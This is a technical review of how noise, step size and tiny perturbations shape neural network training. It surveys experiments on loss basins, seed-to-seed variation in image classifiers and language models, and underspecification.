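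So noise undid the lasting effects of a bad start in a real network, which the training loss could not have done by itself. Not every kind of training noise necessarily has this effect. *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection* (Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier, 2024) compares several kinds in the limit of small steps. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each update, moves the weights along the minima faster than label noise does, by a factor of order 1/η. Ordinary batch noise produces no movement on either time scale. Damian and colleagues construct a case in which batch noise drives the weights around a cycle forever.

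These results mostly concern models that can fit their data perfectly. Blanc and colleagues point out that training with label noise is equivalent to training on a data set that contains each example twice, once with a label that is too high and once with one that is too low. Data that no model can fit exactly might therefore produce the same drift without added noise. Ordinary text resembles such data, since the same words can continue in different ways, but the theorem does not cover it.

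Something similar seems to happen in brains, where neuroscientists call it representational drift. The group of neurons that responds to a familiar place or smell can change over days or weeks while the animal's behaviour stays the same. Likewise, a and b change in the two-factor model while their product stays the same. But we can infer little about the cause from this resemblance, because a random walk, a steady push or learning something unrelated could each change the neural code in this way.

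### Collapse onto simpler networks

Noise can also hold weights at a point that the training loss pushes them away from. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) starts from sets of weights that SGD can never leave once it has entered them. One example is a neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. The gradient for the incoming weights contains the outgoing weights as a factor, and the gradient for the outgoing weights contains the neuron's activity. Both factors are zero on every example, so no batch changes these weights. Another example is two neurons in the same layer with identical weights, which receive identical updates and so stay identical. A layer of 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs that could become identical.

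Both the curvature and the noise affect whether SGD approaches such a set. Suppose a weight is close to zero, and the loss has a curvature of −5 on half of the examples and 4 on the other half. The average curvature is −0.5, so zero is a local maximum of the training loss. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent on all the data multiplies the weight by 1.05 per update, moving it away from zero. SGD with one example at a time multiplies it by 1.5 or by 0.6. One update of each kind multiplies it by 0.9, so the weight typically shrinks. After 100 updates, the weight in a typical run has fallen to about 0.005 of its starting size, but a few runs with very large weights raise the average over many runs to 130 times the starting size.

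Whether the weight escapes depends on the step size. At 0.01 the two factors are 1.05 and 0.96, and the weight escapes because their product is slightly above 1. The dividing line is a step size of 0.05. Chen and colleagues give the corresponding condition for a single weight in continuous time, which is that the set attracts SGD if the curvature of the loss plus half the curvature of the noise strength is positive. The noise strength is proportional to the step size divided by the batch size, so larger steps and smaller batches make collapse possible on steeper ridges.

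Pemantle's theorem, which rules out settling at unstable points, does not apply here because the noise near such a point is proportional to the distance from it.

In trained networks, Chen and colleagues found neurons that had vanished or become copies of others. They argue that losing neurons can improve performance on new data because the remaining network is simpler, and that this explains why a long early phase with large steps helps. The effect corrects small random differences between neurons, but it also removes differences that training would have amplified and made useful.

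### When the steps are too large for the curvature

On a quadratic loss, gradient descent is stable only if the sharpness stays below 2/η. A neural network's sharpness changes during training, and in 2021 Cohen and colleagues reported that gradient descent on all the data, without batch noise, often pushes it past this limit. *Surprising Instabilities in Training Deep Networks and a Theoretical Analysis* (Sun, Lao and colleagues, 2022) describes the sharpness in their finding as rising above 2/η and then oscillating slightly above it, while the loss continues to fall overall. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

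A quadratic approximation cannot explain why the weights do not fly off, because its curvature never changes. The self-stabilisation account adds the next term of the approximation, which describes how the sharpness varies from place to place. Two weights are enough to see the mechanism. Let x be the deviation along the sharp direction and let y be a weight that sets the sharpness, with the local loss

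L = ½yx² − 0.5y

The second term gives y a steady push upwards, in imitation of the rise in sharpness during training. With a step size of 0.1 the updates are

x(t+1) = (1 − 0.1y) · x(t)

y(t+1) = y(t) + 0.1 · (0.5 − ½x(t)²)

While x is tiny, y rises by 0.05 per update. Once y passes 20, x changes sign at every update and grows in magnitude, by 10% per update at y = 21. This growth has no visible effect on y at first, but when the magnitude of x reaches 2, y falls by 0.15 per update. After y drops below 20, x shrinks again, and the upward push on y can restart the process.

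Deviations grow at the original position, and the growing oscillation carries the weights to a flatter region. The correction happens there, where the ordinary restoring force damps the oscillation. The weights need not return to where the oscillation began.

Batch noise or label noise can have a similar effect before the curvature reaches the limit. In the table at the start of this section, the extra loss from noise rises from 0.05 to 5 as the curvature goes from 10 to 19.9, so places with lower sharpness become much more favourable. Damian and colleagues find the same steep rise in their penalty near 2/η, and suggest that it may make SGD with large steps less prone to the edge of stability.

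Sun and colleagues offer a more specific explanation based on the activation function, which turns a neuron's input into its output. Some activation functions bend sharply near zero and are almost straight elsewhere. In their analysis, weights in the bending range can be unstable at a step size that is safe outside it. The instability drives the weights out of the range, and the data may later push them back in. Sun and colleagues call this a restrained instability.

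A test of the idea used a one-layer network and a single training image. At step sizes of 0.01 and 0.03, the product of step size and sharpness stayed below 2. At 0.05, 0.07 and 0.09, the loss oscillated and the product at times exceeded 2, but training did not break down. Above 0.1, the loss diverged. So growth can stop by itself when the step size is moderately too large, but not at every step size.

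Deeper networks may need smaller step sizes to train stably. In another test by Sun and colleagues, on images of handwritten zeros and ones, the largest stable step size was between 90 and 100 for a one-layer network and between 10 and 20 for a two-layer network. These networks are very small, and the exact values depend on the task.

### Rounding errors on either side of the limit

The smallest perturbations make the change from shrinking to growth easy to see. Sun and colleagues replaced the update ηg by (η/k) · (kg), where k is an odd number such as 3. The two expressions are mathematically equal, but a computer rounds them differently, which can change the last binary digit of the result, a relative error of about one part in eight million.

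They trained an image classifier, ResNet-56, with a standard recipe that started at a step size of 0.1. They fixed the starting weights and all other sources of chance, then tried six values of k with each of six data orders. The standard deviation of test accuracy averaged 0.16 percentage points when only k changed. It was 0.17 when the data order changed, although the random choice of batches disturbs the gradient about 100 million times as much as the rounding does. The difference in weights between a run and its perturbed copy grew rapidly and then levelled off.

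The values 0.16 and 0.17 are nearly equal, which suggests that the size of the original perturbation hardly matters once growth has stopped. For example, if an error of one part in eight million grew by 10% per update, it would be as large as the weight after about 170 updates. After that, the shape of the loss limits the difference.

To test whether the step size causes the growth, Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison with several fixed step sizes. They gave the smaller steps proportionally more updates, so that each run could move about equally far. The rounding errors shrank during training when the step size was below a certain threshold and grew when it was above. The one-layer network showed the same pattern, with a threshold of 0.03. At step sizes between 0.03 and 0.1, the errors grew quickly and then levelled off.

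The first suspected cause was the activation function of ResNet-56, whose slope jumps at zero, so a tiny rounding error there can change a gradient completely. But a smooth replacement left the spread in accuracy almost unchanged, at 0.15 points. The effect also appeared with another network, another data set and Adam, a widely used alternative to SGD.

Keeping every step below the threshold would prevent this growth but would slow training. Sun and colleagues suggest using small steps only for the weights and periods in which the instability occurs, but they have no simple method for finding where and when it occurs.

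## Experiments that disturb one training run and compare it with its copy

Sun and colleagues altered the rounding of every update, so their experiment could not show when during training a deviation grows. To find out, researchers perturb a run only once. They train a network up to a chosen step, copy it, change one copy slightly, and finish training both on the same batches in the same order. Without the change, the finished networks would be identical to the last digit. Any difference between them therefore comes from the change and how the rest of training affected it.

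### How to compare two finished copies

The simplest measure is the distance between the two sets of weights, the square root of the sum of their squared differences. It also counts differences that don't affect the outputs, such as movement in a flat direction.

The loss barrier is closer to behaviour. The experimenter blends the weights of copies A and B in different proportions α and computes the loss L of each blend. The barrier is the largest value, over all α between 0 and 1, of

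L(αA + (1−α)B) − αL(A) − (1−α)L(B)

In the two-factor model, where ab should equal 6, the settings (2, 3) and (3, 2) both have zero loss. Their midpoint is (2.5, 2.5), whose product is 6.25, so the barrier is only 0.03. The settings (1, 6) and (6, 1) also have zero loss, but their midpoint is (3.5, 3.5), whose product is 12.25, so the barrier is 19.5. A curved path along ab = 6 would keep the loss at zero in both cases, so a high barrier only means that the loss rises a lot along the straight path.

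Researchers say two networks are in the same loss basin if the barrier between them is close to zero. A loss basin is more loosely defined than a basin of attraction, because two networks in the same loss basin can have different weights, and further training may not bring them together.

A barrier can also arise merely because the two copies order their neurons differently. The neurons in a layer have no fixed order, so swapping two of them along with all their connections moves the weights but leaves every output unchanged. Blending a network with a reordered version of itself mixes unrelated neurons, and the result usually performs worse than the original. Researchers use matching programs to reorder one copy's neurons to resemble the other's before measuring the barrier again. A layer of 20 neurons already has more than 10¹⁸ possible orders, so a program can miss the best one.

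Another measure, angular centred kernel alignment (CKA), avoids the ordering problem. The experimenter gives both networks the same inputs, records which inputs produce similar activity in a late layer of each network, and compares the two patterns of similarity. The result is an angle from 0 degrees for matching patterns to 90 degrees for unrelated ones.

### Different data orders from a common start

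An early version of the experiment let the noise continue after the split. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, copied image classifiers at various points in training and gave each copy its own data order and random image alterations. They measured the barrier in test error and called a network stable if the barrier stayed below two percentage points.

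| Network | Images | Share of training after which the network was stable |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (a far larger photograph collection) | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

When the other four networks split at the start of training, blends of the finished copies did no better than random guessing. On the training images, ResNet-50 became stable later than the table shows, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any point tested.

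Copies that split late have less time to move apart, which could produce the same trend. To test this, Frankle and colleagues gave late copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 a full-length training run with the step-size schedule restarted, and the barriers did not change. Shrinking steps cannot explain the result for ResNet-20 either, because the network was stable after 2,000 updates and its step size stayed at 0.1 for the first 32,000. The stability must therefore come from a change in the network's own state.

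*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the experiment with a deeper network, ResNet-110, and again finds that later splits lead to lower loss along the straight path between the copies. It also finds that rises in curvature along this path matter relatively more late in training. Such a rise can help keep noisy runs apart even where the loss is nearly level, because noise increases the loss more where curvature is higher.

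Because the copies in these experiments receive different noise at every step, a high barrier could come from thousands of separate perturbations or from the growth of the first one.

### Changing one bit

Summers and Dinneen removed this ambiguity by switching off all other noise and changing a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent, in one case from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. They trained a ResNet-14 on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs, or passes through the data. The accuracies of the changed and unchanged copies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two, and 10.42 after three. At the end of training, the two networks scored 90.12% and 90.0%.

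They then repeated the one-bit change 100 times, changing a different randomly chosen weight each time. Pairs of the resulting networks disagreed on 10.6% of the test images, compared with 10.7% for pairs trained with every source of chance varied. The two kinds of variation also had similar effects in a small language model and a larger classifier trained on ImageNet. The match was weaker on handwritten digits, where one-bit changes produced 0.30% disagreement and all sources together produced 0.56%.

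The perturbation grows only in a network with at least one hidden layer, meaning a layer between input and output. In a linear model, which has no hidden layers, the perturbed run stayed extremely close to the original throughout training, and no test predictions changed. The loss of such a model has no separate valleys. Adding one fully connected hidden layer raised disagreement to 23.4%.

Summers and Dinneen also tried step sizes from 0.1 to 0.4, several momentum values, Adam, and a cap on the size of gradients, but none reduced the variability. A step-size threshold like the one in Sun and colleagues' experiments could still exist below 0.1.

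### When a perturbation decides the basin

Kwok and colleagues perturbed one of two copies once and measured the loss barrier between them, varying the size and timing of the perturbation. They trained both copies of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with identical batches and image alterations, and checked that unperturbed copies stayed exactly the same. Some perturbations followed the direction of an extra gradient from a random batch, and others a random direction. A perturbation of size 1% was about 1% as large as the network's starting weights.

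At the start of training, a perturbation of 0.01% reliably led to a large barrier. Changing a single weight out of about a million was also enough, even though this change was smaller than ordinary hardware noise. The same perturbations left much lower barriers when applied 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only perturbations of about 10% left any barrier.

The early gain in stability came during the warm-up, when the step size rises gradually from a low value. The network therefore became less sensitive while the steps were getting larger, which again suggests that its state had changed. At the start, the direction of the perturbation mattered little, and both random and gradient directions led to high barriers. Later, the network withstood perturbations in random directions better than those in gradient directions.

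Reordering the neurons did not lower the barriers. Kwok and colleagues take this as evidence that the copies had learned different functions, since the same matching method somewhat lowers barriers between networks with different starting weights. They acknowledge that a better method might lower the barriers between the copies too. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) aligns independently trained networks with a wider set of transformations, including rotations of a layer's internal coordinates. The wider set matters most for transformers, the design behind current language models, where a barrier that remains after reordering may still come from mismatched coordinates.

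Other measurements support Kwok and colleagues' interpretation for ResNet-20. The copies' internal representations differed more when the barrier was higher. Averaging the predictions of two copies also improved accuracy more when their representations differed more. Averaging would not improve accuracy if the two networks computed the same function.

The deviations did not grow as in the simple recursion. The curves for different perturbation sizes were almost indistinguishable, and neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially over training. If every step had multiplied a small deviation by the same factor, a perturbation a thousand times smaller would have left the copies a thousand times closer at any later step. Rapid growth up to a limit, followed by slower separation, could produce the observed pattern, but Kwok and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

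*Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) considers why such tiny changes might matter. It shows that training a minimal network on eight data points can satisfy conditions sufficient for "riddled" basins of attraction. In a riddled basin, every starting point has others arbitrarily close to it that lead to a different end state, so measuring the starting weights more precisely would not make the outcome predictable. Analyzing a large network directly is not feasible, so it is unknown whether ResNet-20's basins have this structure.

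### What makes training less sensitive

Kwok and colleagues found that a warm-up ten times as long made training ResNet-20 more stable. Replacing ResNet-20 with a wider and shallower network with a similar number of weights also improved stability. The two changes together helped more than either did alone, but perturbations at the start of training still left barriers. Training with Adam was less stable than training with SGD.

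The evidence on batch size is inconsistent. In their main text, Kwok and colleagues write that batches four times as large improved stability and that weight decay reduced it, but in an appendix they report the opposite for both. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) cites earlier work in which large batches and small steps counteracted noise from the data order. That work does not resolve the inconsistency, because larger batches weaken this noise, and that advantage disappears when both copies see the same batches.

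Most practical systems are pre-trained on a large general data set, then fine-tuned, which means training them for a shorter period on a particular task. Kwok and colleagues also perturbed networks during fine-tuning, and found that image classifiers were much more stable at this stage than at random starting weights, especially after long pre-training.

This rule did not hold for language models. The group fine-tuned published checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) of MultiBERT, a version of Google's language model BERT, taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pre-training steps. On two tasks, judging whether a passage answers a question and whether one sentence follows from another, the last checkpoint led to the highest barriers. Longer pre-training also made OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, less stable when the group fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems.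 The group suggests that long pre-training may fit a model so closely to its original data that it becomes brittle. Each fine-tuning result averages only two runs.

### The same solution or an equally good one

Despite its lower stability, the last MultiBERT checkpoint reached 91% test accuracy after fine-tuning on the question-answering task, against 84% for the first. Training can therefore correct a perturbed run's performance without restoring the solution it would otherwise have found, since the perturbed and unperturbed copies can both reach a low loss in different basins.

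Copies that stay in one basin still do not return to the same weights. Kwok and colleagues fully pre-trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the 100-category version of the photograph set, then perturbed it near the start of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. The finished copies were 39.4 units apart after a perturbation of 0.001% and 40.4 units apart after one a thousand times larger, yet the barrier rounded to zero in both cases. The copies had moved apart until the initial size of the perturbation hardly mattered, but they stayed within a region of low loss.

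This also helps explain an apparent conflict over timing. Summers and Dinneen trained their networks identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs before switching the noise on, and final accuracy still varied almost as much as with noise from the start. Yet Frankle and colleagues' ResNet-20 was already stable by 3% of training. The two studies used different networks and training recipes, but they also measured different things. Networks without a barrier between them can still give different answers to individual examples, so the basin a network ends up in can be settled long before its answers are.

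A disturbed run is also not guaranteed to reach an equally good solution. Frankle and colleagues removed most of the weights from trained networks, reset the remaining ones to their starting values and trained again. A standard ResNet-20 treated this way was unstable and ended up 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the full network. With a lower step size or a long warm-up, the reduced network was stable and matched the full network's accuracy. *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026) describes a more severe failure in a simulated running robot that learns from rewards. One brief jump in the step size permanently ruined training with the PPO algorithm, but SAC and TD3 continued to learn steadily.

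### Perturbing the pre-training of language models

Two experiments from 2026 apply the copy design to language model pre-training. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 copies of GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, using eight random seeds with four runs each. They left one run per seed unchanged. In the other three, they replaced one of the 256 texts in the batch at step 200 of 9,536. The replacement contained a short passage about a real person, a similar passage about an invented one, or random characters.

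The finished runs were on average 235 units from their unperturbed copies, 44% of the distance between runs with different seeds. The average barrier was 0.148, 3% of the 4.93 barrier between runs with different seeds. The content of the text had no detectable effect on either measure. Speck and Shepard conclude that the perturbation moved the model within its basin but not out of it.

That conclusion depends on how strictly one defines a basin. A barrier of 0.148 means the blended model gives the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability about 14% lower in geometric mean. Kwok and colleagues would count any barrier clearly above zero as a sign of separate basins. The comparison with seeds is also imperfect, because networks trained from different seeds have their neurons arranged differently, which inflates the distance between them.

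The perturbation's effect on predictions became undetectable, while the weights kept moving apart. Fifty steps after the replacement, models that had seen one of the two readable passages predicted it measurably better than models that had seen the other. By the end, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect an advantage for either passage. The test was not sensitive enough to rule out a lasting effect of the original size for the real person, but it was for the invented person, so the model seems to have lost what it learned from that passage. After the same passage, the distance between the weights was 1.4 at step 249, 8.7 at step 299, 220 around the midpoint and 237 at the end. Had the distance kept multiplying at its early rate, it would have passed 237 before step 400.

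In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested how small perturbations affect a model's individual answers. They trained a model with 77 million weights for 5,000 steps and perturbed copies of it at ten points during training, with a relative size of about one part in 100,000. When they perturbed the weights at step 2,000 and trained for 200 more steps, the perturbed and unperturbed copies preferred different next tokens in 35.7% of cases and gave different answers to 16.2% of benchmark questions, although the loss hardly changed. The same perturbation at step 4,000 had almost no effect.

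Many of the changed predictions were near-ties, so a small shift in probabilities could change the model's first choice without much effect on the average loss. The effects of changed benchmark answers on accuracy partly cancelled out. On one set of 200 questions, 28 answers changed and accuracy stayed at exactly 56%. When the models wrote longer texts, each changed token altered the input for all later ones, and only 0.8% of the texts remained identical.

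Adam keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares, and perturbing either average separated the copies about as much as perturbing the weights. Restoring a model's weights would therefore not fully undo a perturbation that remained in these averages.

Liu and colleagues found the sensitive period between steps 1,500 and 3,500 for three seeds, surprisingly late compared with Kwok and colleagues' results. But Liu and colleagues measured updates and outputs, which can differ between copies that share a basin. Step size also explains much of the pattern. Across the ten points, it had a correlation of 0.98 with how far the copies' updates had separated after 200 steps. Shrinking the updates and damping Adam's averages during sensitive periods cut the disagreement over next tokens from 35.7% to 0.83%, but it also raised the final loss from 3.92 to 4.03.

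The group also continued training OLMo-2 1B, an open model with about 1.5 billion weights. Perturbed copies disagreed on only 2.3% of next tokens, both after 200 steps and after 1,000. The milder response could be due to the model's size, its long previous training or the step size, and the experiment does not separate these explanations. OLMo-2 1B is also small by current standards, and the group did not perturb it near its random starting weights, where image classifiers are most sensitive. Testing early training in a much larger model, and following the effect to the end of training, would require two complete pre-training runs that match bit for bit until the perturbation.

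## Studies that repeat the same training with different random seeds

A one-bit change at the start of training can cause almost as much disagreement between models as a new seed. To see how much such changes affect the finished model, researchers train the same network on the same data many times, changing only the seed. The resulting models usually have nearly the same accuracy on new examples that resemble the training data, but they can behave in opposite ways on other inputs.

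### 60,000 runs of one recipe

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for four lengths, including zero epochs (no training), with 60,000 runs of each. The figures below are in percentage points.

| Epochs | Standard deviation of test accuracy | Gap between best and worst run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 | 13.2 |
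| 4 | 0.56 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 1.4 |

After 64 epochs the average accuracy was 94.42%, and a few runs exceeded 95%. To find out whether these networks were better, Jordan divided the 10,000 test images into two halves. The top quarter of runs on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 percentage points. After four epochs, by contrast, runs that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other.

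Across training runs, classifying one image correctly is also almost independent of classifying another correctly. For example, 36.2% of the fully trained networks classified a certain image correctly, and 60.7% classified a second image correctly. If the errors were independent, 0.362 × 0.607, or 21.97%, of the networks would get both right. The actual figure was 21.83%. Among nearly 50 million pairs of test images, only five departed from independence by two percentage points or more.

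Test accuracy then behaves like the average of n coin flips, each with its own bias. If a share ε of runs misclassify an image, that image contributes a variance of ε(1−ε), and the variance of the test accuracy is the sum of these terms divided by n². This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value is 0.149. The small excess comes from real differences between the networks. The difference in variances, 0.149² − 0.145², gives a standard deviation of about 0.034 points for the true accuracy, meaning the accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images. Jordan's estimate is 0.033, so the variance of the true accuracy is about 20 times smaller than the variance on the test set. For the four-epoch runs, Jordan's estimate is 0.52 points.

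After long training, nearly every seed therefore produces a model with the same overall accuracy, but the models still differ in the answers they give. The step size affects how closely their accuracies agree. Jordan tried step sizes from about 0.001 to 4, with 1,000 runs of each, and 0.5 gave both the highest accuracy and the smallest spread between runs. Doubling the step size to 1 raised the standard deviation of test-set accuracy only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but it raised the estimated variance of the true accuracy fivefold.

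### Why calibrated runs must disagree

Jordan attributes the remaining disagreement to calibration, a property that Jiang and colleagues described in 2021. Suppose ten photographs each get the label "cat" from 70% of runs and "dog" from 30%. The runs are calibrated if seven of the photographs show cats and three show dogs.

On each photograph, 70% of the runs answer "cat", so 30% are wrong if it shows a cat and 70% are wrong if it shows a dog. Since 70% of the photographs show cats and 30% show dogs, the average error rate is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%. The probability that two runs disagree about a photograph is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, which is also 42%. More generally, if a share q of the runs answer "cat" and the same share of the photographs show cats, both rates are 2q(1−q). Two calibrated runs therefore disagree as often as a single run makes a mistake, so they can always agree only if they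 make no mistakes.

The formula for the spread follows from the same calculation. The variance on a single photograph is q(1−q), which is half the error rate. If the true accuracy hardly varies, the variance of accuracy on a test set of n examples is therefore

error rate / (2n)

With an error rate of 10% and 10,000 examples, the standard deviation is 0.22 percentage points. Jordan tested the formula on all 511 two-class tasks that can be made by splitting the ten CIFAR-10 categories into two groups, and it predicted the measured spreads almost exactly. With k classes and n examples, calibration gives only a lower limit on the variance, the error rate divided by nk.

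Many collections of networks are approximately calibrated, but learning does not require calibration. A linear classifier with a penalty on large weights has a single best setting, so all its runs end there and make the same mistakes. In Jordan's test, the accuracy of these runs had a standard deviation below 0.01 points.

How much of the error varies between runs also depends on the training setup. Jordan lowered accuracy to about 87.5% either by removing the random image alterations or by removing 80% of the training data. The first change produced 3.5 times as much variance in accuracy between runs as the second. Combining the predictions of many runs raised accuracy to 91.2% without the alterations but only to 89.8% with less data, so the smaller data set left more error that averaging could not remove.

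### Where similar scores hide different rules

Jordan found two exceptions to the pattern of equal quality between runs. One was the larger version of BERT, fine-tuned 1,000 times to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Its true accuracy had an estimated standard deviation of 2.08 points across runs, against 0.21 for the smaller version. Choosing the best of several runs therefore gives a better model with the larger version, but mostly selects for luck on the test with the smaller one.

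The other exception was test data that differed from the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated a standard deviation in true accuracy of 0.034 percentage points for ordinary ImageNet photographs and 0.257 for sketches of the same kinds of object. Seeds that did well on sketches did no better than others on photographs of objects in unusual settings, so seeds were not good or bad in general.

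These differences are still small, but they become far larger when a test distinguishes between two rules that give similar results on the training data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pre-trained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small output layer differed between runs. On the standard test, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

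They then used a test set called HANS, which contains examples where simple shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to judge that a second sentence follows from the first whenever all its words appear in the first. A model using this shortcut would wrongly conclude that "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". On examples with subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, while guessing would give 50%.

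Some errors hardly varied between runs. When the first sentence was passive, as in "The senators were helped by the managers", every run wrongly classified sentences like "The senators helped the managers" as following from it at least 96% of the time. These errors are bias in the classical sense, and training with another seed would not remove them.

Even on the standard test, the runs shared many mistakes. Pairs of runs disagreed on 6.9% of the examples, whereas calibrated runs with an error rate of about 16% would disagree on 16%. All 100 runs got the same 526 of the 9,815 examples wrong. Some of those examples have questionable labels, and the shared pre-trained weights may explain some of the other shared mistakes.

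*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of these models by Juneja and colleagues. Sorting the models by their success on the word-overlap examples in HANS gave essentially the same two groups as sorting them by loss basin. The more successful group used sentence structure, while the other treated a sentence almost as an unordered collection of words. Fine-tuning from identical pre-trained weights had therefore produced models in two basins that used different rules. Both rules scored about the same on the standard test, so the training objective did little to favour one over the other.

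### What the training data leave undetermined

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on new data of the same kind. They distinguish underspecification from the problem of a misleading data set. If doctors have drawn ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, the marks help predict the diagnosis, and every well-trained run should learn to use them. In an underspecified problem, a good rule fits the data, but so do others, so the learned rule and any defect in it differ from run to run.

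Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Let β be the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D the number of days that person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and the case counts determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.4 with D = 5 and β = 0.25 with D = 20 both give growth of 0.2 per day, but the standard equations predict that 15% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and 48% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early case counts, the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting started.

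A model with two weights shows why more training doesn't help. Let its output be a·x + b·z, and suppose that x and z are both 1 in every training example, with a right answer of 1. The gradient is the same for a and b, so each update changes both by the same amount. Training brings a + b to 1, but a − b keeps its starting value forever:

| Starting weights (a, b) | Final weights (a, b) | Output when x = 1, z = 1 | Output when x = 1, z = 0 |
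|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, −0.1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| −0.3, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |

The training loss corrects any deviation in the third column and none in the fourth. Batch noise does not change a − b either.

A few informative examples can create a weak restoring force. Suppose 1% of the training examples have x = 1 and z = 0, and the right answer is still 1. The only perfect solution is now a = 1 and b = 0. With a step size of 0.1 and all the data in every update, training halves an error in the sum in about three updates, but takes about 1,400 to halve an error in how the sum divides between a and b. If a run stops earlier, its final weights still depend partly on its starting weights.

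In large networks, researchers cannot list the undetermined directions, but they can look for behaviour that changes with the seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet from scratch. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger image classifier, 30 times from one pre-trained checkpoint. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

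| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict which runs would do best on the distorted ones. BiT was far more accurate than ResNet-50, but its runs still differed about 20 times as much on images with altered contrast as on ordinary ones. So a larger model with more pre-training can do better on average and still be underspecified.

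The same group fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' performance varied more on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data than on the standard test. Two of the copies had similar confidence levels on images from familiar cameras but clearly different levels on images from the new one, a difference that testing only with familiar cameras would have missed.

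McCoy and colleagues suggest using training data that cover more kinds of sentences, or models with a stronger built-in preference for the right kind of rule. In the two-weight model, the first remedy corresponds to adding examples with z = 0. Weight decay adds a built-in preference, as in the second remedy, by shrinking the difference between a and b. It makes different seeds agree on roughly a = b = 0.5, which is wrong if only x matters, so seeds can agree without having learned the intended rule.

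### Abilities that only some seeds acquire

Pre-training a language model many times is expensive, so most such studies use small models. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues compared ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run took 143,000 steps on a dataset of about 300 billion tokens, and the seed determined both the starting weights and the contents of each batch.

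Runs of the same size usually had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but they agreed only moderately on individual answers. Their agreement at the end of training, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was about 0.5. On a test with four equally popular options, this means two runs give the same answer to about 62.5% of the questions, compared with 25% by chance.

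Agreement between runs fell from about 0.7 around step 1,000 to 0.5 by about step 10,000. The group suspects that the models all defaulted to the same wrong answers early in training. If so, the runs' answers diverged as they became more accurate.

In two of the ten runs with 410 million weights, the loss jumped and accuracy fell suddenly. Both runs finished more than two standard deviations from the average on at least one test. Training had not brought them back to the level of the other runs by the end.

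Average scores can also hide a split between success and failure. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of seeds to train small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs formed two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. Larger models were more likely to succeed. A researcher who trains one model of each size could therefore see a sudden jump in ability even though the probability of success rises gradually.

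Zhao and colleagues then turned to Qwen2.5, a family of published language models. They replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, 80 times for each setting, and trained the models further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The results for the version with half a billion weights depended on the share of MMLU questions:

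- With 5% MMLU, most runs scored near 0% because they did not answer in the required format.
- With 10%, some runs stayed near 0% and others reached 25% or more, where 25% is the score from guessing.
- With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around or above 25%.

The version with 1.5 billion weights reached this level in every run with only 10% MMLU. Much of this "ability" is just the answer format. The randomised layers are also only a substitute for full pre-training. The split also appears in the loss on the MMLU questions, so it is not caused by scoring answers as right or wrong. The overall training loss showed no such groups.

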